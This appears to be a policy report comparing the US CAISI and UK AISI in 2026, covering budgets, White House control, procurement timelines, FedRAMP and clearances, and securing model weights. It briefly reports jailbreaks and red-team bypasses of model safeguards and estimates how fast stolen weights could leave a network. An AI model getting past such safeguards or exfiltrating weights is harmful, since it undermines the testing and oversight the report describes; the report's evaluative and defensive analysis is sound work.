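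CAISI had been more visible three months earlier, when OpenAI's April 2026 card for GPT-5.5 listed separate CAISI evaluations of the model's biology and hacking abilities, the latter next to UK AISI's. The table of contents in the GPT-5.6 card omits headings at that level of detail, so the lack of a CAISI heading there doesn't prove that CAISI had no part in testing GPT-5.6. An evaluation of a model's abilities may also find no vulnerabilities to list. CAISI's annual budget was the same in April and July, so a budget cut can't explain why it became less visible.

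Two cards are also too small a sample to show that CAISI's staff achieved less per person than UK AISI's. If developers credited the two institutes in proportion to their staff, each of the seven sections would have a three-in-four chance of going to UK AISI, and UK AISI would get all seven about 13% of the time (0.75⁷ ≈ 0.13). The real chance is probably higher, because an institute that already has access to a model for one kind of test is well placed to do others.

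The cards also give little information about whether a finding changed anything. Forkast, a trade news site, points out that the US government disabled Fable 5 in June because of jailbreaks and lifted its controls on 1 July. OpenAI then released GPT-5.6 broadly, even though UK AISI had found jailbreaks in it that Forkast considers potentially more severe than those in Fable 5.

### The American centre in 2026

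In April 2026 the White House removed CAISI's new director, Collin Burns, after four days. Burns had been a researcher at Anthropic, and Transformer links his removal partly to the administration's dislike of the company. Reuters, citing The Information, reported that at about the same time Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick invited Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, to help manage the centre. Chris Fall took over as director.

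In June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models. President Trump had signed an order on frontier models on 2 June. According to a letter from Senator Ted Budd's office (2026), the order gave the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency the job of developing a classified test of hacking ability. Budd, a Republican, sent the letter to Kratsios and Cairncross on 26 June and asked them to let CAISI publish as much of its research as possible.

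Fall resigned in July after about three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). Since then the head of NIST has also served as the centre's acting director.

The plan to move three senior officials to the White House became public on 12 October. They would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. On 8 November the Associated Press reported the informal arrangement with a White House office and said critics feared for the centre's independence.

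### The administration's reasons and the critics' case

National security appears to be the reason for the June halt. Budd's letter cites a Wall Street Journal headline linking the administration's tighter control of CAISI to growing security concerns. A reasonable argument for secrecy is that a detailed report on the attacks a model can carry out could show a hostile government which model to steal. This argument is weaker for Chinese open-weight models, which such a government can already download and test. Budd accepted the security concerns but wanted the NSA and CAISI to work together. He argued that CAISI's public reports helped other researchers and let businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models.

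A White House official gave The Information a different reason for the October plan. The official said problems coordinating with the Commerce Department had shown that CAISSI's leaders needed to be closer to the people making decisions about AI.

The dispute over Mythos and Fable somewhat supports this. Fall held technical meetings with Anthropic and administration officials, but according to Transformer, it was Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and White House Chief of Staff Susie Wiles who pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic on reopening access. ABC News reported that some people hope moving the centre closer to the president would give it more prominence and perhaps more money.

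Critics worry that the White House could change or play down the centre's findings to please the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told the Associated Press that she hoped such institutions would have nonpartisan or bipartisan experts. The centre publishes so little that outsiders have no good way to tell whether the White House has interfered with its findings.

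An institute close to political leaders can still speak up. Jade Leung, UK AISI's chief technology officer, was also the prime minister's AI adviser. In September she became the institute's vice-chair and security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce (Cabinet Office, 2026, *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*). In November the institute's directors wrote to Prime Minister Andy Burnham (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). The next day he read parts of the letter to MPs and promised to publish it that afternoon (transcript in Byrne, 2026, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*).

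The New York Times reported that UK AISI also keeps a lot of its research private and shares it only with certain agencies and companies. But it publishes enough for outsiders to examine many of its methods and results, including results that embarrass developers.

H.R. 9363, the bill that would give the centre a permanent legal basis, also calls for a study of moving it from NIST to another Commerce office or making it a separate agency within the department. Transformer reports that lawmakers have also discussed moving it to the Energy, State or War department. One argument for leaving Commerce is that the department's mission of promoting economic growth could conflict with a safety finding that delays a product.

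### What CAISI did with a small budget

CAISI is widely thought to have some of the strongest technical staff in Washington, according to Transformer. Its head of AI safety in July was Paul Christiano, who used to lead model alignment work at OpenAI. The centre has since lost staff, and on a team of about 30, a single resignation can end a type of testing if only that employee knows how to run it.

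CAISI's best-known publications are its evaluations of Chinese models. In September 2025 it reported security weaknesses in DeepSeek's models, and on 1 May 2026 it published an evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, according to Senator Budd's office. The AI Security Institute has also published a test of V4 Pro's hacking ability. The two institutes did similar work on this model, although one had about six times the other's money.

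Open-weight models suit a small institute because it can test them without having to meet a launch date. The developer can't withdraw a model that people have already downloaded, so the institute can repeat its tests when it has better tools. Even including chips, one evaluation costs little compared with a permanent staff.

CAISI also tested American models before it lost the freedom to publish. It found flaws in ChatGPT Agent in 2025, and its work on GPT-5.5 covered both biology and hacking. About $15 million a year was therefore enough for useful tests of both American and Chinese models, though not necessarily for thorough tests of every important release. UK AISI also studies persuasion, safeguards, monitoring and the effect of token budgets, and CAISI, at a third of its size, could not do all of that at the same depth. OpenAI, whose models CAISI tests, has asked policymakers to give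 the centre more money and support.

### How much of the gap comes from resources

UK AISI's larger output has several possible explanations, and more than one is probably right.

| Explanation | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Money and staff | UK AISI has about three times the staff and studies more subjects | CAISI had two sections in OpenAI's April card on the same budget |
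| The halt to publication | CAISI's assessments stopped in June without a budget cut | UK AISI was already publishing more before then |
| Access to models | UK AISI was the only government body outside the US to get Mythos in April | CAISI seems to have tested Mythos too and had agreements with several developers |
| Changes of leadership | CAISI lost two directors in four months | UK AISI also changed directors in 2026 and kept publishing |
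| Secret work elsewhere | The NSA has a role in classified testing of frontier models | Outsiders cannot see how much testing it does |

As the last explanation implies, CAISI's budget isn't everything the United States spends on testing AI. If the NSA does a large share of the work, comparing the two institutes exaggerates the gap between the two governments. The comparison would still be fair for what the public can learn from each institute.

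UK AISI's larger budget may help it build relationships with developers, but it doesn't guarantee access to their models either. UK AISI published its findings on Mythos six days after Anthropic announced the model in April. It was also able to test Mythos 5 after a US government review had restricted that model to selected American organisations, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. But Anthropic didn't submit Mythos 5.1, even though UK AISI's budget for the year had not changed.

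Resources probably explain most of the difference in the range and depth of research. Three times as many people can cover more subjects and repeat tests on more models. Britain's budget plan to 2030 also makes it easier to start multi-year projects, whereas CAISSI's funding comes one year at a time.

Money explains less of the difference in the system cards. UK AISI found its first jailbreak of Fable 5 in a few hours, and its red team (the staff who attack models to find weaknesses) took about six hours to get past the safeguards on a new version of ChatGPT in the spring, according to The New York Times. A centre with 30 people could find that much time. But those hours don't include building the tools and hiring people who can use them, and a small centre would struggle to repeat the effort for every new model.

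A lack of resources explains almost none of the drop in CAISI's publications since June. CAISI had already published such assessments on the same annual budget, and publishing a finished one costs very little. If Congress gave CAISI a budget as large as UK AISI's while the administration kept the halt in place, the centre could run many more tests, but outsiders would learn little more about the results.

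## What audits show about government purchasing

More money helps an evaluator only if it can buy computing and expertise before a model's release. In the United States, an agency that already has a suitable contract can often place an order in five to seven weeks. An agency that needs a new contract usually waits three to six months, and a protest from a losing bidder can extend the wait by up to 100 days.

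### Six weeks to buy $2 million of computing

Suppose CAISSI learns that the model for the hospital test will arrive in six weeks. It wants to buy $2 million of cloud computing and pay $300,000 for a contractor who knows how hospital networks fail. The rules and lead times in this hypothetical example are real.

CAISI first needs the money, because an agency may spend only what Congress has appropriated. Most money for running costs expires at the end of the fiscal year, but Congress normally lets NIST keep its research money until it is spent, so CAISI's main difficulty would be the amount. $2 million is a fifth of the maximum Congress allowed it for fiscal 2026, and about twice its yearly computing budget at IFP's figure of 8%. Processing a funding document can also take seven working days, according to the Interior Business Center, a federal office that buys for other agencies.

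CAISSI's staff then describe what they want, estimate its cost without relying on a seller, and research who could supply it. The Interior office starts timing the purchase only when it has all of this. Evaluators find the description unusually hard to write because they can't be sure in advance how many tokens they will need.

The price determines how formal the purchase must be. Three limits rose on 1 October 2025, according to George Mason University's *FAROut September 15, 2025* (2025):

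| Limit | Before | Since October 2025 | What it allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Micro-purchase | $10,000 | $15,000 | Buying without competing quotes |
| Simplified acquisition | $250,000 | $350,000 | Lighter procedures for most purchases |
| Simplified commercial purchase | $7.5 million | $9 million | Lighter procedures for certain products and services sold to the public |

The cloud computing should fall under the $9 million limit, because companies sell it to anyone. The $300,000 contractor now falls under the simplified acquisition limit, but would have exceeded it a year earlier. CAISSI is not allowed to split the $2 million into 134 micro-purchases to avoid competition.

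Even under the lighter procedures, an agency normally has to seek competing offers and record why it chose one. It can skip competition if only one supplier will do or the need is urgent, but poor planning doesn't count as urgency. A surprise model release might count, but the case would be weak for an agency whose job is to test new models, since it should plan for releases.

### How long each route takes

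The Interior office publishes goals for the time from a complete request to an award. The goals are in calendar days, so six weeks is 42 days. The dollar bands predate the October 2025 changes.

| Route | Goal | Within six weeks? |
|---|---|---|
| New competitive contract, $150,000 to $10 million | 90–180 days | No |
| Commercial purchase, $150,000 to $7 million | 45–180 days | No, by three days at best |
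| Order for services under a government-wide contract | 60–180 days | No |
| Competitive order under the office's own standing contracts, up to $10 million | 45–120 days | No, by three days at best |
| Order without competition under those contracts, up to $700,000 | 30–45 days | Probably |
| Simple change to an existing contract, such as using an option | Up to 20 days | Yes |

Under these goals, CAISSI could hire the contractor in time if the office already had a suitable contract and a reason to skip competition. It could get the computing in time only by using an option in an existing contract. Marine Corps Installations West's *Procurement Administrative Lead Time* lists 150 days for services costing between $50,000 and $7 million, which is no more encouraging.

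Records of actual purchases seem more encouraging. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, analysed Pentagon awards above $250,000 from fiscal 2019 to 2022. For awards under $10 million, GAO's *Defense Contracts* (2024) reports a median of 90 days for a new contract and 18 days for an order under an existing one.

The 18-day figure is misleading for an evaluator because nearly a third of all the orders came from the Defense Logistics Agency, which buys many routine supplies with the help of computers and reported that almost 90% of its orders took less than a day. The medians for the Army, Navy and Air Force were 35 to 48 days. Even those figures leave out planning, because GAO counted only from the request for offers.

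Awards made without competition were no faster in these data. In 2022 they took a median of 35 days, compared with 31 for competed awards, although the two groups may have covered different kinds of purchase. The difference between contract types was larger. New fixed-price contracts took 77 days, while those that reimburse the contractor's costs took 209. Part of that gap probably reflects size, since the cost-reimbursement contracts were worth more on average. Still, CAISSI would have reason to define the hospital specialist's work precisely enough for a fixed price.

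The average time also varied by agency, from 47 days at the Department of Homeland Security to 298 at the US Agency for International Development, according to older figures reported by Federal News Network.

### Terms an agency cannot accept

Cloud and AI companies' standard terms often require the customer to cover the company's costs if someone sues over the customer's use. Federal officials may not make an open-ended promise of this kind, because the Antideficiency Act bars them from committing money that Congress has not provided. A standard clause in federal contracts makes such a promise unenforceable against the government. The seller has to accept that clause, and a seller new to federal contracts may want its lawyers to study it first. Automatic renewals raise the same problem under the Antideficiency Act. Limits on paying in advance can also make prepaid computing credits hard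 to buy.

CAISSI would also need to negotiate an exemption from developers' usage policies, which often forbid the attacks that a tester needs to try. It would need the right to publish its results and to share them with UK AISI. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) reports that the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) bought an AI tool that assesses disaster damage from aerial images, but could not share the output with state and federal partners because it had not secured the data rights at the start.

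### When a losing bidder protests

A company that thinks an agency treated it unfairly can protest to GAO, which has 100 days to decide. If the company files early enough, the agency generally has to stop work on the contract until GAO decides, unless it can show an urgent need to continue. For a six-week purchase, a delay that long would mean missing the test.

Protests are uncommon, though. GAO received 1,658 cases across all agencies in fiscal 2022, when the Pentagon alone made 57,081 awards above $250,000. Even if every case had concerned one of those awards, that would be about three cases per hundred awards. Filings have fallen 39% since 2016, according to Jenner & Block's *Annual GAO Bid Protest Statistics*.

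GAO (2025) reports 1,688 bid protest cases in fiscal 2025. GAO decided 380 protests on their merits and upheld 53 of them, or 14%. Protesters got some kind of relief 52% of the time, mostly because agencies chose to correct the problem before a decision. Washington Technology's *Bid protest system working as intended, GAO data shows* (2025) takes this as evidence that most protesters have legitimate concerns. That is plausible, but agencies don't have to explain why they make corrections, and some may do so because correcting a purchase is quicker than defending it.

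An agency can also reduce the risk of a protest through its choice of contract. GAO generally cannot hear protests against civilian orders of $10 million or less under contracts that several suppliers share. This limit does not apply to orders from the General Services Administration's (GSA's) catalogue of pre-approved suppliers, so two equally quick routes can carry different risks.

A court case can last much longer than 100 days. In July 2018 the Pentagon sought bids for the Joint Enterprise Defense Infrastructure (JEDI), a cloud contract worth up to $10 billion over ten years. Oracle challenged the terms before the Pentagon chose a winner. Microsoft won in October 2019, and Amazon sued the next month, alleging errors in the scoring and improper pressure from President Trump. A judge stopped work in February 2020. The Pentagon reviewed the bids and chose Microsoft again that September,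 but the case continued. In July 2021 the Pentagon cancelled the contract, saying its needs had changed. In December 2022 it awarded a replacement to Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle.

JEDI was 5,000 times the size of CAISSI's hypothetical $2 million purchase, and few companies would go to court over that amount. Companies also had more reason to sue over JEDI because a single winner would have held the whole contract for up to a decade. Its replacement gave each of the main rivals a share, so they had less reason to sue.

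### Faster routes and their limits

The most useful shortcut is a contract that someone else has already negotiated. GSA runs its catalogue for the whole government, and in August 2025 it reported agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google under a programme called OneGov. These give agencies access to the companies' AI models, but a catalogue is unlikely to include the version without refusal training that the hospital test needs. An existing contract can also limit what the buyer may ask for. FEMA used one to get an AI tool that drafts disaster plans, because a new contract would have missed its deadlines, but FEMA then could not require the supplier to keep testing the tool after the award.

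One agency can also buy through another, as the Interior office's customers do. This gives a small evaluator access to experienced buyers and ready-made contracts, but the two agencies first have to agree on the work and transfer the money.

Other transactions are agreements that mostly fall outside the normal purchasing rules. In July 2025 the Pentagon used them for deals of up to $200 million each with four leading AI companies. Agencies can use them to negotiate intellectual property and accounting terms that would otherwise put companies off. The America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* says that many civilian agencies have no authority to use them and recommends that Congress extend that authority to all of them. This might speed up purchasing less than supporters expect, since the Interior office allows up to 120 days for such agreements. GAO has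 also found that other transactions risk reducing accountability and transparency.

Under a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA), a federal laboratory and a company work on a project together. The laboratory may contribute staff, equipment and facilities and may accept money from the company, but it cannot pay the company. CAISI therefore couldn't use a CRADA to buy $2 million of computing from a cloud company, but the company could contribute that computing to a joint project.

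Prizes suit work that outsiders can do independently, such as finding new jailbreaks. The agency has to publish rules and wait for entries, and it can't be sure that a particular expert will take part.

Free credits from developers are probably the quickest way for an evaluator to get tokens, but they give the developer some control over how thorough the test is. A developer could donate too few credits for a proper test and still truthfully report that a government body had tested its model. An evaluator could reduce this risk by agreeing on the amount in writing beforehand, keeping the right to buy more, and publishing the token limit with the result.

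If the government paid full price, it would no longer be accepting a gift, but it would still depend on the developer, because a closed model runs only where its developer allows. Even the $2 million cloud purchase could create a conflict of interest, because Google and Microsoft are among the largest sellers of cloud computing and both have agreed to let CAISI test their models.

### The routes CAISSI has used

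CAISSI's best-documented partnership is with Scale AI, which built the DualChem chemistry benchmark. According to FedScoop, the agreement is a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA), and the idea came from the company's talks with the centre. In Scale's tests, models averaged about 50% accuracy. They usually answered even questions they had identified as potentially dangerous, and they were no more likely to refuse when the risk was high and the benefit low.

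Scale says it could repeat the work in any subject the government cares about, but it is not a neutral supplier. It sells data and testing to private companies as well as governments. Meta, which develops frontier models, bought 49% of Scale in June 2025, four months after the partnership was announced. Readers have to trust Scale to keep the unpublished questions from its other customers and its part-owner. Scale also says that the government has to make the final analysis and the policy decisions, but this helps only if CAISI has enough chemists to check the benchmark.

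CAISSI has also paid outsiders. SecureBio (2026), a research group that studies biological threats, reports an award from the centre to develop biological evaluations. Developers submit models to CAISSI under separate agreements, which provide access but aren't purchases. It is not publicly known whether developers charge CAISSI for the tokens it uses to test those models.

### What auditors found

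GAO's 2026 audit is the most detailed review of how federal agencies buy AI. The auditors examined 13 purchases at the Pentagon, Homeland Security, Veterans Affairs and GSA, including 44 contracts and agreements from September 2018 to February 2025. They also interviewed officials at those agencies and the Commerce Department. They chose the purchases for variety, so the audit can show what goes wrong but not how often.

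Officials at all five agencies said that traditional timetables suited AI poorly. Senior leaders at Veterans Affairs said ordinary contracts can take two years to award, which they blamed on market research requirements and an approval process that can last a year. Their figure is an estimate from frustrated buyers, whereas the Pentagon medians come from records of more than 200,000 awards. But the Pentagon medians exclude market research and much of the approval process, so a purchase recorded as taking 90 days could have begun a year before its recorded start.

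Prices were another shared problem. The Army turned down a supplier that wanted about $300,000 per vehicle per year for targeting software in combat vehicles, or more than $500 million a year for the fleet. Officials on another Army project said that buyers often budget for training a model but forget the infrastructure it needs afterwards. An evaluator could make a similar mistake by budgeting for tokens but not for the machines that run the imitation hospital.

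All five agencies also lacked experts to help with purchasing. At Veterans Affairs, officials on one project struggled to set good criteria for choosing a supplier because they had too little technical expertise. CAISSI is better placed because its engineers can judge what a supplier offers, but working on bids takes them away from testing.

At least three of the 13 tools are no longer in use. One was a Veterans Affairs system that looked for signs of suicide risk in survey answers. The department dropped it in January 2023 because it didn't improve enough on existing tools to justify its cost, and nobody wrote down the lessons for the department's other suicide-prevention projects. None of the four agencies whose purchases GAO examined collected such lessons systematically. GAO recommended that they start, and all four agreed.

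In Britain, the National Audit Office surveyed 89 public bodies for its 2024 report *Use of artificial intelligence in government*, and 87 replied. Of those that replied, 37% had deployed AI, and 70% called skills a barrier. Its 2025 report on technology suppliers found that departments spend at least £14 billion a year on digital purchases but have too few people who understand both technology and contracts. Auditors in both countries found a shortage of knowledgeable buyers, which faster procedures alone would not fix.

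### What the rules protect

Open competition guards against favouritism and bribery, and it can lower prices. An evaluator also has reason to want it because a private deal with a company whose models it tests would make its findings look less independent.

GAO upheld a protest against the Air Force for departing from its own terms when choosing military satellite terminals. The Air Force had told bidders that their equipment had to be certified when they submitted their offers. ATP Gov offered a certified terminal for about $300 million, but the Air Force chose a $180 million offer whose terminal still needed certification after a modification. ATP said it would have offered a different, more capable terminal if it had known that certification could wait. GAO concluded that the Air Force could have had more effective competition if it had asked for what it needed.

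The Air Force nevertheless refused to reopen the purchase. ATP had filed too late for the work to stop automatically, and the Air Force argued that starting again would cause unacceptable delays and harm national security. The mistake came to light under the rules, but ATP still did not get the contract, so these lengthy rules offer less protection than they might seem to.

Competition can also help when the market changes quickly. A senior GSA official compared today's AI companies to the search engines of the early 2000s and warned against committing to the next AltaVista. Officials on Maven, a Pentagon project that uses AI to find potential targets in images, gave small contracts to several suppliers and tested their products before buying on a larger scale. An evaluator could do the same with cloud companies months before it needs their services.

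### The rewrite of the American rules

In April 2025 President Trump ordered an overhaul of the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the main rulebook for federal purchases, to keep only provisions that are required by law or needed for sound purchasing. The council that oversees the regulation published new model text, and agencies had 30 days to adopt it through temporary exceptions, according to the National Law Review. The council proposed the first four of 12 planned permanent rules on 23 June 2026, covering 20 parts of the regulation, according to *FAR Council Begins Rulemaking to Implement FAR Overhaul* (2026). One of the four would create a process for rules to expire (Hogan Lovells, *FAR Council releases multiple RFO proposed rules*).

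The White House budget office (OMB, 2026) said that purchasing should be judged partly by whether agencies can deliver faster. The changes generally require agencies to buy commercial products where possible and, in some circumstances, to use GSA's catalogue and other government-wide contracts. This should help with the $2 million of cloud computing, which is a standard product, but it will help less with the hospital specialist, whose work is unlikely to be listed in a catalogue.

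The higher dollar limits came from a separate inflation adjustment, which agencies make every five years (Federal Register, 2025). The council can't change laws passed by Congress, including those that set yearly budgets, the ban on open-ended indemnities and GAO's 100-day deadline. GAO's figures for the Pentagon end in 2022, so they cannot show whether the overhaul has made purchases faster.

### Europe's tender and Britain's new law

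The EU AI Office has bought much of its testing expertise in advance. Its tender for technical help was worth €9.08 million in six lots, according to Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*. Five lots covered different kinds of risk, and *Your AI safety org could get EU funding up to €9.08M* gives the value of four:

| Lot | Value |
|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks | €1.8 million |
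| Hacking | €2 million |
| Loss of control | €1.8 million |
| Harmful manipulation | €1.2 million |
| Risks to society, and tools for testing agents (two lots, derived) | €2.28 million |

The contractors for the five risk lots brief the European Commission on new models and develop tests that stay private to it. They also provide larger studies on demand, such as red-teaming and uplift studies, according to the Commission's tender notice, *Artificial Intelligence Act*. The lot for testing agents includes software and support with cloud infrastructure. With contracts like these, the AI Office could order a hospital test without starting a new competition.

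Setting this up took more than six months. Werner (2025) reported in *EU AI Office Opens €9 Million Tender for GPAI Safety Monitoring* that the tender was open by 17 July 2025, with bids due on 25 August. The non-profit FAR.AI announced on 2 February 2026, at least 200 days after the tender opened, that its group had won the CBRN lot. That is near the Interior office's goals for an American contract of similar size, which rise from 90–180 days to 180–270 days at $10 million. The announcement came exactly six months before the Commission's enforcement powers took effect. A dispute or a second round of bidding could have used up much of that time.

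The sums are small for the work involved. According to *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026), six organisations, including subcontractors, will share the CBRN work over three years. Spread evenly, the lot's value comes to €600,000 a year, which would pay for fewer than two employees at IFP's prices.

The AI Office also depends on a small pool of suppliers. SecureBio belongs to the winning CBRN group and has worked for CAISSI. FAR.AI is also a subcontractor on the manipulation lot. Technopolis Group, which won the work on risks to society, had helped the AI Office prepare its code of practice for developers. Using the same specialists in the EU and the US may save money and make results easier to compare, but a mistake in one group's method could affect both governments' results.

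British purchases fall under the Procurement Act 2023, which in February 2025 replaced rules inherited from the EU. The Act allows a public body to award a contract without competition only for limited reasons, and the body usually has to publish a transparency notice first. If a supplier sues during a short waiting period, the body generally cannot sign the contract until the court decides the case or allows it to sign.

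UK AISI used this route for the International AI Safety Report, a scientific review for which it provides the secretariat. It needed an organisation that could recruit and pay experts to work on the report. DSIT published the transparency notice, *International Resource* (2025), on 23 April 2025 and the award notice, for £720,000, on 19 May. The 26 days between the notices would fit within the hospital test's six weeks, but they exclude the time officials spent preparing the purchase. UK AISI often doesn't need to buy computing power itself, because it has priority access to chips the British government has already paid for.

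## What records show about security approval of systems and people

After signing a contract, a US agency can't use what it has bought until officials accept the security risk of the computer system, any cloud service it uses and the people who will see secrets. Approval of cloud services has become much faster since 2024, but a top-secret clearance took about eight months in late 2024. The approval rules may not be the main cause of delay, though. In 2026 the US cyber defence agency waited nine weeks for a frontier model, and the public evidence points mostly to White House policy as the reason.

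| Approval | What it covers | Who decides | Typical time | What an evaluator can't do while waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authorisation to operate | One computer system in one agency | A senior official of that agency | Months for a new system | Run tests on that system |
| FedRAMP certification | A cloud service that handles unclassified government information | The FedRAMP office, after an assessment | About five weeks in 2025, probably excluding preparation | Reuse a finished security review of the service |
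| Security clearance | One person | Government officials, after a background check | About eight months for top secret in late 2024 | Show that person classified material |

### Approving a computer system

To set up new machines for the imitation hospital, CAISSI's engineers would first describe the system and rate how much harm a breach would do. They would then choose protections from a catalogue that NIST, the centre's parent agency, writes for the whole government. These cover matters such as who can log in, what the machines record and which networks they can reach. An assessor would check the protections and list the weaknesses, and the authorising official would decide whether to accept the remaining risk. The official could also approve the system with conditions, such as a deadline for fixing a flaw.

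Agencies publish no common figure for how long security approval takes or what it costs. Most of the cost is staff time, and a system built on an approved platform needs less new work. While the engineers wait for approval, they can write tasks and improve the scaffold on approved machines, but they can't run the hospital test on the new ones.

An official who signs a security approval may take the blame for a breach but is unlikely to get much credit for a test that finishes on time. This gives officials a reason to ask for one more check, even when the delay does more harm than the remaining risk.

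### FedRAMP before and after its reform

Under FedRAMP, agencies do not each have to assess the same cloud service from scratch. OMB's *Modernizing the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP)*, the 2024 memo behind the current reform, describes the aim as a consistent and reusable process. Under the older route, a company usually finds an agency to sponsor it, changes its service to meet federal requirements and pays an independent assessor. Other agencies can then reuse the result, but each still signs its own authorisation to operate.

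In its 2024 review, GAO found problems at each of these steps. Cloud companies told the auditors that they struggled to find sponsors, had to rebuild infrastructure to meet the requirements and dealt with inconsistent assessors. Agencies and companies estimated costs ranging from tens of thousands of dollars to millions. GAO recommended that GSA, which runs FedRAMP, set firm dates for issuing clearer guidance, and GSA agreed, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Pushes OMB, GSA to Finalize FedRAMP Work*.

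Under the sponsor requirement, an evaluator that wants a tool no other agency needs may have to act as sponsor itself, and a body with about 30 staff has few people to spare for that.

FedRAMP (2025) said in a July progress report that by mid-2024 it had approved fewer than 350 services in ten years and had more than 75 waiting for review. Approvals took over a year on average. GSA (2025) said in August 2025 that it had cut this to about five weeks. According to FedRAMP's official timeline, the program made 144 approvals in the fiscal year that ended that September, about three times the old yearly average, and cleared its backlog.

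The new process, called FedRAMP 20x, can't explain most of this improvement, because it had produced only 12 pilot approvals by then. Staffing was probably a bigger reason. FedRAMP (2025) says in its review of the year that it had assigned nearly its entire staff to the backlog, and that "final review" took less than 30 days. The five-week figure probably covers a similar stage, in which case it excludes the months a company spends preparing.

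FedRAMP 20x replaces many written descriptions of security with measurements that software can check. Its first pilot attracted 26 complete applications in under three months, but FedRAMP reviewed only 13 during that phase, according to FedRAMP's *20x Phase 1 Recap*. This was partly because FedRAMP couldn't meet with companies during the government shutdown from 1 October to 13 November 2025. In a second pilot, for services that need stronger protection, FedRAMP had approved eight of 14 applications by March 2026.

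FedRAMP opened the new process more widely in summer 2026 and began replacing its old security levels with classes, from A for entry-level services to D for the most sensitive. It also retired "FedRAMP Ready", an older first step towards approval. Companies can still use recent readiness assessments to apply for Class A (FedRAMP, 2026). Class C roughly matches the old "moderate" level, the most common in FedRAMP's catalogue.

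Will (2026) reports in *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full ‘Class C’ certification* that the AI search company Perplexity received the first full Class C certification in the autumn. By early November, seven services had full Class A certification and none had full Class B or D. OpenAI's ChatGPT had a pilot Class C certification, and nearly 100 products were in the queue, including some from Anthropic. The first full certification of any class came more than 17 months after 20x was announced.

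The reform has removed a long queue, but few services have been through the new process in its final form. The reform also helps ordinary users of AI more than testers. In August 2025, GSA gave priority to conversational AI meant for "routine and repeated use by federal workers" (GSA, 2025). A model without refusal training doesn't fit that description, and its developer has little reason to seek certification for a version that only a few evaluators will use.

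Agencies can save time by starting the purchase and the security review together. *VA Says FedRAMP Certification Not Required for Cloud Contract Bids* (Edwards, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the Department of Veterans Affairs told suppliers they didn't need FedRAMP certification to win a cloud contract. This lets more companies compete, but the department still has to approve a system before using it.

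### Clearing a person

The security clearance process can start only once an American has a job offer or contract that requires a clearance. The candidate then fills in a long form about past addresses, foreign contacts, money and drug use. Investigators check records and, for a top secret clearance, interview people who know the candidate. Other officials weigh the results and decide whether to grant the clearance. The employer can sometimes grant interim access, though not to the most sensitive programmes.

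The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, which carries out most of these checks, reports average times for only the fastest 90% of cases. In late 2024, these averages were about eight months for a contractor's initial top-secret clearance and between four and five months for a secret clearance. The averages for all cases were longer. The hiring agency pays several thousand dollars for a top-secret investigation, which is little compared with the salary of a specialist who can't do the whole job while waiting for clearance.

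A new employee can still do unclassified work while waiting for security approval. In the hospital test, the employee could build the network and read ordinary transcripts but couldn't compare the model's methods with intelligence about real attackers. An employee hired to make that comparison can't do so for most of the first year.

Britain has had similar trouble. In January 2023 the National Audit Office reported that UK Security Vetting, the government's central vetting service, was repeatedly missing its targets for developed vetting, the check needed for regular access to top-secret material. It warned that the delays could hold up departments' work. The Cabinet Office, which runs the service, adopted a recovery plan, and MPs on the Public Accounts Committee pressed it on the same failures later that year.

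Citizenship can limit hiring more than waiting times do. With rare exceptions, the United States gives clearances only to its own citizens, and many AI researchers there are foreign nationals. Britain doesn't automatically exclude foreigners, but it usually expects years of residence so that investigators have records to check. An institute that requires clearances for every technical post loses some of its best candidates regardless of pay.

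### Why AI tests fit the rules badly

Approval works best when a system stays much the same for years. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and released Mythos 5 nine weeks later, on 9 June. A researcher who applied for a top-secret clearance on 7 April would, at the average 2024 processing time, get it in about the second week of December, by which time Anthropic had also released Mythos 5.1 and 5.2.

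UK AISI estimates that the length of hacking tasks models can complete doubles every 4.7 months. At that rate, it grows by about a third during a nine-week delay and more than triples during an eight-month one. Open-weight models have recently caught up with closed ones at hacking in four to seven months, so a tester who waits eight months may start work after anyone can download a model with the same abilities.

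A new model can also make an approved system riskier even if the hardware stays the same. If the authorising official approved the imitation hospital for a model that rarely got past the first server, the same safeguards may not contain a model that can find unknown flaws. Requiring a new approval for every model would delay each test, but without any later review, the first approval would stop being a reliable guide to the risk.

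Hacking tests also need password crackers and working exploits, which an agency's security tools are designed to block. The scaffold runs commands that the model wrote seconds earlier, so nobody can review them all beforehand. If the model runs on the developer's chips, engineers can't completely isolate the network. They have to leave one connection open to exchange text with the developer and make sure that nothing else can use it.

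Some of the knowledge behind chemical, biological and nuclear tests is classified, as is some of the information IFP expects CAISI to draw on when it studies how countries use AI. An institute can divide this work by having cleared specialists decide which answers would help a weapon builder, while uncleared engineers write the scaffold and run harmless versions of the tasks. But the engineers would then struggle to tell whether a surprising score came from the model or a badly designed task, because they couldn't see the answer key.

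### What it would take to hold the weights

An evaluator that queries a model through an API has to protect its tests and its account, but one that holds a closed model's weights has to protect the whole product from foreign intelligence services, which may be willing to spend years trying to steal it.

The size of the weights helps defenders somewhat. If the weights take up one terabyte, a thief who controls a one-gigabit-per-second connection could copy them in a little over two hours. If the evaluator limits all outgoing traffic to one megabit per second, the same theft would take about 93 days, which gives guards much longer to notice. The limit hardly slows the tests, because it still allows roughly 30,000 tokens of text per second.

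A traffic limit doesn't stop an employee from carrying data out on a portable drive, so the evaluator would also need locked rooms, strict control over storage devices and a rule that two people must approve any copy. Its chips would have to be inside the protected area, and its administrators would need background checks. The proposed "CAISI+" would have such facilities, and setting it up would cost at least ten times CAISI's total funding for fiscal 2026.

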